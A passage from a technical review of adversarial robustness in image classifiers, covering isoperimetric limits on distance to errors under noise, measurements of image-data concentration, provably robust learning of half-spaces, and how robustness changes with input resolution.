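where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's ℓp length. For p = 2 this factor is s. Prescott and colleagues note that it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains the bound, because even approximating the factor is NP-hard for most p.

For ℓ∞, replacing ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_∞ in the formula with the largest standard deviation of any single noise coordinate gives a sharper limit. This holds because the i-th coordinate of Σ^(1/2)u is the inner product of u with the i-th row of Σ^(1/2), and that row's length is the standard deviation of the i-th noise coordinate. A half-space perpendicular to the coordinate with the largest standard deviation attains the limit. In the brightness example, the limit is 0.234, while the general formula gives 1.31.

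#### The same number, a much larger change

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.233 is far weaker than an ℓ2 limit of 0.233, because it allows every colour value to change by 59 brightness steps instead of about one. With noise of scale 0.1, the bound guarantees that half of the noisy copies have an error within 8 steps only if the error rate is at least 38%.

The extremal classifier in ℓ∞ depends on one colour value of one pixel. Suppose instead that the boundary is perpendicular to a unit vector w and at ℓ2 distance t. Changing each coordinate by c, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w, moves the input c|w|₁ closer to the boundary, so the ℓ∞ distance is t/|w|₁. If all entries of w have the same magnitude, |w|₁ = √n and the ℓ∞ distance is √n times smaller than the ℓ2 distance. It is then 0.0042, or about one brightness step.

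Under ℓ1, the best attack puts the whole change on the coordinate with the greatest weight, so the distance is t/|w|_∞. Prescott and colleagues prove the general formula for ℓp, t/|w|_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The table applies this formula to three half-spaces, all with σ = 0.1, μ = 1% and n = 3,072.

| Error set | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space perpendicular to one axis | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
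| Half-space with random weights | about 3.5 | 0.233 | 0.0053 |
| Half-space with equal weights | 12.9 | 0.233 | 0.0042 |
| Limit for any error set | 12.9 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The median ℓ1 distance is at most −√n·σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is √n times the ℓ2 limit, because a vector's ℓ1 length is at most √n times its ℓ2 length. A half-space with equal weights reaches this limit. For p between 1 and 2, the same reasoning gives a factor of n^(1/p − 1/2).

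The smoothing guarantee changes in the opposite way. A change of at most c in each of n coordinates has ℓ2 length at most c√n, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.233 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0042. The error rate alone cannot guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius, because a half-space with equal weights has errors at that distance.

### Measuring the concentration of real images

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody had left open whether photographs are concentrated enough to make errors near most of them unavoidable. Prescott and colleagues used the generalised inequality to design a test of this.

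They ask how small the enlargement of a set can be if the set contains at least a share α of the images. Call the smallest possible share h. Any classifier with an error rate of at least α then has an error within distance r of at least a share h of the images, so its accuracy under attack is at most 1 − h. (Their definition counts x′ as an error when the classifier's answer differs from the true label of x′ itself.)

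Searching over all sets is infeasible, so Prescott and colleagues search only over half-spaces. Half-spaces are optimal for some Gaussian distributions, and their enlargements are also half-spaces, so it is easy to count the images inside them. The normal vector of the best half-space should point in a direction in which the images vary a lot, so that few of them lie just outside the boundary. For ℓ∞ distance, the normal vector should also have most of its weight on a few coordinates.

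The search starts from the principal components of the images, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation. It raises each component's weights to various powers, keeping their signs, which gradually turns the direction towards the nearest coordinate axis. For each candidate direction, it places the boundary so that a share α of the images lies beyond it. It then keeps the half-space with the smallest enlargement.

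Prescott and colleagues chose the half-space using half of each dataset, measured it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They compared their method with a 2019 method by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans. For ℓ∞ distance, the 2019 method searches over regions outside a collection of boxes. One of the datasets was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

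| Data | Minimum share α | ℓ∞ distance | Enlargement, 2019 method | Enlargement, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 coordinates | 5% | 1.0 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| Gaussian, 784 coordinates | 50% | 1.0 | no useful result | 84.2% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

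For the Gaussian data, the isoperimetric inequality gives the exact answers, 26.0% and 84.1%. The half-space method nearly matches both, and about 1,000 samples were enough to bring it within one percentage point of 26.0%.

On CIFAR-10, the chosen half-space contained 5.2% of the test images, and enlarging it by 8/255 (8 brightness steps) raised this to only 6.3%. A classifier that erred only in this half-space could therefore be wrong on about 5% of the images and still be right on more than 93% of them under attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of the image data is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these benchmarks.

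Their heuristic search doesn't weaken the conclusion, because every set that contains enough images gives an upper limit on h, and a better search could only lower that limit. Sampling error is also small. The 30,000 test images played no part in choosing the half-space, so the standard error on 6.3% is about 0.14 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that a robust classifier can exist without there being a way to train one. The classifier in the argument gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space, and Prescott and colleagues say that it may not be learnable. The result removes one reason to think that robust image classifiers are impossible, but it doesn't explain why training doesn't find them.

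Even if the images were Gaussian, they could be too weakly concentrated in ℓ∞ distance to explain the success of attacks of size 8/255. Suppose the most variable colour value had a standard deviation of 0.25. A half-space with its boundary perpendicular to that coordinate axis and containing 5% of the images would grow to contain only Φ(−1.645 + 0.031/0.25) = 6.4% when expanded by 8/255.

### Learning classifiers that few inputs lie close to switching

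Researchers have also looked for training algorithms with provable robustness on data whose distribution is known to be well behaved. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) defines a classifier's boundary volume at radius r as the probability that a random input lies within ℓ2 distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. This counts every change of label, including correct ones.

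For standard Gaussian inputs, a half-space has a boundary volume of at most 2r/√(2π), or about 0.8r. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classifier that assigns each of two labels half the time has a boundary volume of at least 2Φ(r) − 1, which is also about 0.8r for small r. So the best such a classifier can achieve is a boundary volume proportional to r.

The fastest known algorithms for learning half-spaces from imperfectly labelled data fit a polynomial to the labels and classify by its sign, instead of returning a half-space. Such a classifier can be almost as accurate as the best half-space and yet very fragile. For example, the sign of the product of k coordinates changes whenever any one of them changes sign. With k = 100, about 55% of Gaussian inputs have at least one of these coordinates within 0.01 of zero, whereas at most 0.8% lie that close to the boundary of a half-space.

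Lange and Vasilyan keep the polynomial but constrain how often random noise changes its sign. They then apply a correction that resembles randomized smoothing. It estimates how often noise changes each input's label and switches the label if this happens too often. There may be no single threshold for the polynomial that satisfies all the requirements, so the algorithm divides the space into four slabs and uses a different threshold in each.

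The resulting classifier has an error rate of at most opt + O(ε) and a boundary volume of O(r + ε), where opt is the error rate of the best half-space, ε is a chosen accuracy, and O(·) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The running time in d dimensions is d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. This matches the best algorithm without a robustness guarantee.

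The guarantee requires inputs with mean zero, the same variance in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a log-concave density, meaning its logarithm is concave. Gaussians and suitably scaled uniform distributions on cubes qualify. Images that fall into well-separated groups don't meet the requirement, because a log-concave density can't have two separate peaks.

Assuming P = BPP, a standard conjecture that efficient algorithms don't need randomness, a variant of the algorithm also comes with a robustness test that users can run on any input. The test always rejects if a point within distance r of the input has a different label, and for classifiers from this algorithm it accepts all but a fraction O(r + ε) of inputs. A buyer of a trained classifier then has to trust the seller about its accuracy but not about its robustness.

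#### Beyond half-spaces

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extends the result, for standard Gaussian inputs, to every two-label classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at all radii r, for some constant K. Its algorithm returns a classifier with boundary volume O(Kr) and an error rate within ε of the best such classifier's. K is O(1) for balls, O(√(log m)) for intersections of m half-spaces, and O(d^(1/4)) for convex sets.

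The correction from the 2025 paper doesn't extend to these classifiers. For example, a classifier might give one label inside a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart, and the other label everywhere else. Noise of scale around r almost always carries a point out of the band, so the correction changes every label inside the band to the outside label.

The new algorithm adds an extra coordinate a to the polynomial, giving Q(x, a), and uses Q(x, 0) for predictions. It requires Q to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x. Compare Q at (x, r) and at (y, 0), where y is within r of x. On a straight path between them, a falls by r while x moves by at most r, so the fall in a outweighs anything gained by moving x. This gives Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r), and the same argument in reverse gives

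Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every y within r of x.

If the threshold for the label lies outside this interval, no perturbation of length r can change the label of x. A threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1 falls inside the interval with probability at most the interval's width, and the algorithm keeps the average width at O(Kr). Calculating the exact range of the polynomial around x would be NP-hard. Lange and colleagues report that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra coordinate. The algorithm enforces the condition on Q only approximately and on average, and it smooths Q with Gaussian noise so that the interval is valid, with a small margin, around nearly every input.

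The running time is d^Õ(K²/ε²) when Kr is at most about ε, and d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) in general. These results show what is possible in principle, but they don't give a practical way to train image classifiers. For d = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, even the first running time is 3,072^100, or about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An appendix extends the theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose densities fall off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The extension relies on an approximation result that Pierre Bizeul and Boaz Klartag announced in September 2026. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because if the inputs sit on exponentially many well-separated points, any labelling is robust and a learner may need exponentially many examples to find the right one.

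## 2018–2026: what happens to the bound as the input dimension grows

The number of coordinates, n, does not appear in −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For noise of scale 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the median noisy copy lies within 0.233 of an error whether the input has three coordinates or three million. The noise itself does grow with n, because its length is about σ√n. Dividing the limit by this length cancels σ and leaves

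−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n.

In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise length grows from 0.17 in three dimensions, which is below the limit, to 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, which is 24 times the limit. The same calculation for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates, gives a noise length of 38.8, or 167 times the limit.

A change of length 0.233 is also harder to see in a larger image. Spread evenly over the 224 by 224 image, it moves each value by 0.15 of a brightness step, too little for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker limited to whole steps could make a change of the same length by moving about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one step each.

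### What stays fixed as n grows

Whether errors get closer in higher dimensions depends on how σ changes. If the per-coordinate σ stays the same, the limit on the distance stays at 0.233. The typical length of the noise vector and the diagonal of the cube that contains all images both grow as √n, so the limit shrinks only relative to them.

If the total length L of the noise stays fixed as n grows, σ = L/√n and the limit becomes −LΦ⁻¹(μ)/√n. With L = 5.54, σ is 0.014 for the 224 by 224 image, and the limit falls to 0.033. The factor 1/√n also appears in the earlier results on random directions and on data spread over a sphere, where the relevant length is fixed too. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

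A larger image can also show the same picture in more pixels, most simply by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. A classifier can then average each block to remove much of the noise, so it can tolerate a larger σ at the same error rate. The table compares the three choices, starting from a CIFAR-10 image. Copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block turns 32 by 32 pixels into 224 by 224.

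| Input and noise, μ = 1% | σ | Noise length | Limit on median distance | Limit as a share of the cube's diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 0.1 | 5.54 | 0.233 | 0.42% |
| 224 by 224, same σ | 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.233 | 0.06% |
| 224 by 224, same noise length | 0.014 | 5.54 | 0.033 | 0.009% |
| 224 by 224, copied pixels | 0.7 | 272 | 1.63 | 0.42% |

### Copying every pixel

To derive the last row, let f be a classifier for small images. We can classify a large image by averaging each b by b block and applying f to the result.

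1. Error rate. Add noise of scale bσ to the large image. The average of b² independent numbers with standard deviation bσ has standard deviation σ. After averaging, the image is therefore the small image with noise of scale σ, and the error rate is still μ.

2. Shortest change. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. A change of length t to the large image therefore changes the averaged image by at most t/b, so reaching an error of f at distance d takes a change of at least bd.

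3. A change that achieves it. Copy the best change for the small image into every block. Its length is b times the original, or exactly bd.

Every distance to an error is therefore b times as long, and so is the limit, −bσΦ⁻¹(μ). The diagonal of the cube is also b times as long, so the distances and the limit stay the same relative to it. The noise vector becomes b² times as long, but most of it now consists of differences between copies of the same pixel, which averaging the copies removes.

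Cohen and colleagues used the averaging argument to suggest that a network's tolerance for noise should grow with resolution, with σ² proportional to the number of pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) calls this setting artificial because, in practice, people use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail averaging would destroy.

The noise-trained networks of Ford and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, a network trained and tested at σ = 0.25 classified 62.2% of images correctly, about a third below the 95% of an ordinary network without noise. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 75.9% to 54.0%, only at σ = 0.8, about three times as much noise. Enlarging images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 by copying pixels would allow seven times as much. The two tasks differ in much more than resolution,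 so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of resolution alone.

### Big MNIST

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, tested whether dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable by copying pixels to enlarge MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 and 112 by 112. They also proved a theorem about clean images enlarged by copying each pixel into a b by b block. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, a random image of a given class lies within distance ε of an error with probability at least p. Then, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, a random image of that class lies within bε of an error with probability at least p. The converse also holds.

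The proof converts classifiers for large images into classifiers for small images, and vice versa. Any large-image classifier can classify a small image after each pixel is copied into a b×b block. By assumption, some change of length ε to the small image fools this combined classifier. Copying that change into the blocks gives a change of length bε that fools the large-image classifier. The converse uses averaging, as above. The theorem covers all classifiers, including those that don't average, but it involves no random noise.

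In the experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool at higher resolution. With adversarial training, the results matched the prediction, and each doubling of the image width doubled the perturbation needed to fool a given share of the images. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the extra weakness of the ordinary networks came from training, not from the data.

They also suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the best possible robustness for these digits. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because any classifier that averages the blocks also doubles its distances, even if it was fragile to begin with.

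A second comparison used two ten-class datasets of nearly equal dimension, the 56 by 56 digits (3,136 coordinates) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the images within each class.

### Photographs at four resolutions

Copied pixels add no information, whereas a sharper photograph does. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a study that started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 coordinates. They used three collections:

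- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

At each resolution, the researchers trained four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each design came in four versions: an ordinary one, one trained on adversarial examples, one that compresses its input as a JPEG, and one that removes noise from its input. They trained 192 networks in total. For every correctly classified test image, they searched for the smallest change that produced an error. They reported the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of these images.

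The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution. The ℓ2 lengths are converted from the mean squared change by multiplying it by n and taking the square root.

| Images | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
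| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and over 20 for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension grows. That is true if the change is measured per colour value, which is probably the better guide to whether a person would notice it. But the total ℓ2 length of the change grew in all three cases, by factors of 1.3 to 2.7.

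The input dimension n increases 39-fold from the smallest images to the largest. If the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. If the larger images behaved like smaller ones with their pixels copied, the mean squared change would stay constant and the ℓ2 distance would grow by a factor of 6.25. The most robust networks fall between these two cases, closer to constant ℓ2 distance.

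Ordinary networks did worse. For MobileNet on Food-30, the mean squared change fell 28-fold, while the ℓ2 length stayed nearly constant, between 0.38 and 0.47. For ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the mean squared change fell about 130-fold, and the ℓ2 length also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. Identifying an image's generator probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail, which an attacker can alter with very little change to the image.

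The CLIP networks complicate the explanation because they resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so their encoder receives the same input size in all four cases. Yet on Food-30, the mean squared change for the ordinary version still fell 6.5-fold. One likely reason is that a larger image gives the attacker more directions to choose from. With a 64 by 64 image, an attacker controls only 12,288 numbers, and resizing turns changes to these into a blurred subset of the changes that the encoder could receive.

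These figures are limited evidence about the isoperimetric bound. They are distances from clean images, found by a search that may miss nearer errors. The experiments also did not measure error rates under random noise, so the results don't show how much of the trend a change in μ would explain.

#### Attacks that aim for a particular label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked how much further an attacker must go to produce one particular wrong label. They show that for uniformly distributed points in the cube, the extra distance is at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in any dimension, provided the classifier gives the target label to at least a share V₀ of the cube's volume. With V₀ = 1/15, that is 0.93. If the permitted change per colour value stays fixed, the total permitted distance grows as √n, where n is the input dimension, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison.

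In the experiments, the mean squared change needed for a particular label averaged 3.8 times the ordinary one for 64-pixel VegSeed images and 2.3 times for 400-pixel ones. For ResynthDB, the ratio fell and then rose.

The isoperimetric bound also gives separate limits for errors of any kind and for one particular wrong label, and the difference between them doesn't depend on the input dimension n. If 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1 are misclassified but only 0.01% receive one particular wrong label, the nearest error of any kind is at most 0.233 away and the nearest error with that label is at most 0.372 away, a difference of 0.139 between the limits.

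### How much of the cube a class fills

Theorems about noise-free data need an assumption about how the data spreads out. Shafahi and colleagues derived their theorem for data in the cube from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian point gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so this map multiplies distances by at most that factor. A uniformly random point in the cube therefore has a median distance of at most 2.326 × 0.40 = 0.93 to any set that fills 1% of the volume, in any dimension.

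Images of a given class aren't uniformly distributed. Let U be the class's highest density in the cube, where the uniform distribution has density 1. Suppose the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube.

1. All other labels together fill at least half of the cube. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points further than ε from them fill at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) of the volume, which is less than e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

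2. The class puts at most U times that much probability on these safe points.

So a random image of the class is misclassified or has an error within ε with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct the exponent in the published theorem, replacing 2π with π. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and more than 99% of its points have an error within distance 1. U is at least the inverse of the volume a class occupies, so the guarantee can disappear when a class is confined to a small volume.

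Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The volume is e^(−λn), which is extremely small when λ is positive and n is in the thousands. The average λ rose with resolution for all three collections.

| Images | λ at 32 by 32 | λ at 96 by 96 |
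|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

With these values, the theorem's guarantee is positive only when the mean squared change exceeds about λ/π, so it doesn't cover small perturbations. For λ = 0.80 that threshold is 0.25, enough to replace any image with uniform grey. A mean squared change less than 0.3% as large was enough to fool every network in the study on 90% of the images.

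The increase in λ is less certain than its size suggests. At 96 by 96 pixels, n is 27,648, and a box has no volume unless there are more images than coordinates. Each class had only 300 to 4,364 original images, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered them to make at least 30,000 per class. When the number of images barely exceeds n, the box comes out too thin in many directions. For independent Gaussian samples, a standard formula gives a resulting error in λ of about 0.03 for the small images and up to 0.4 for the large ones. The measured increases are between 1.4 and 2.1, so this error would explain only part of them. But altered versions of the same photograph aren't independent, so the true error could be larger.

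### Localised classes and robust classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* connects these small volumes to the existence of robust classifiers. It calls a distribution concentrated if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of the probability and has volume at most Ce^(−nε), for a constant C. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which makes most points close to any large set. Localisation weakens the theorems that rely on concentration of measure.

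The paper proves that localisation is necessary for robustness. Scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier makes errors within ε of at most a share δ of the data. Then for at least one class, the safe points hold 1 − δ of the probability. Let F be the region that receives this class's label, and S the points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies inside F. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of sums of sets, states that the nth root of the volume of F is at least the nth root of the volume of S plus ε times the nth root of the volume of the unit ball. Since F fits inside the unit ball, it follows that

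Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ Vol(F) ≤ e^(−nε) Vol(F).

For CIFAR-10, the smallest ball around the cube has radius 27.7, so a distance of 0.233 corresponds to ε = 0.0084, and e^(−nε) is about 6 in a trillion. The classifier can be robust at this distance only if almost all of a class lies within that fraction of its region. Estimates of λ are about a hundred times larger than 0.0084, so by this measure image classes easily meet the condition.

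Localisation isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The paper therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with errors within ε of at most a share δ + γ of the data. It gives label k to everything within ε of S_k, and the factor of 2 keeps these enlarged sets from overlapping. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check for real images.

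An example on the unit sphere shows how localisation can remove the effect of dimension. Class 1 lies within distance 0.1 of a pole and is concentrated towards it, so that distance from the pole is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut separates the two classes perfectly. A perturbation of length 0.01 along the surface can change the label of only the 10% of class 1 nearest the cut, and of almost none of class 2 when the dimension n is large. The theorem for data on a sphere gives no guarantee here, because the density of class 1 has no upper limit.

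### Noise around a localised class

None of this affects the isoperimetric bound for noisy copies, because the Gaussian in the bound describes the added noise, not the photographs. A distribution containing only one photograph x0 is as localised as possible, since all of its probability is at one point. Adding the noise spreads it into a Gaussian whose shape is known exactly.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest a similar step for image classes that occupy no volume. Adding slight uniform noise to each pixel gives such a class positive volume, so their theorem applies to the noisy images.

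A localised class can still have a robust classifier, which is consistent with the bound. Suppose a classifier is right within 0.5 of every photograph in a class and wrong everywhere else. If the photographs occupy a thin enough set, adding noise of scale 0.1 to a 32 by 32 colour image almost always moves it about 5.5 away from every photograph in the class. The noise error rate is then close to one and the median distance from the noisy copies to an error is zero, but each clean photograph is still at least 0.5 from any error.
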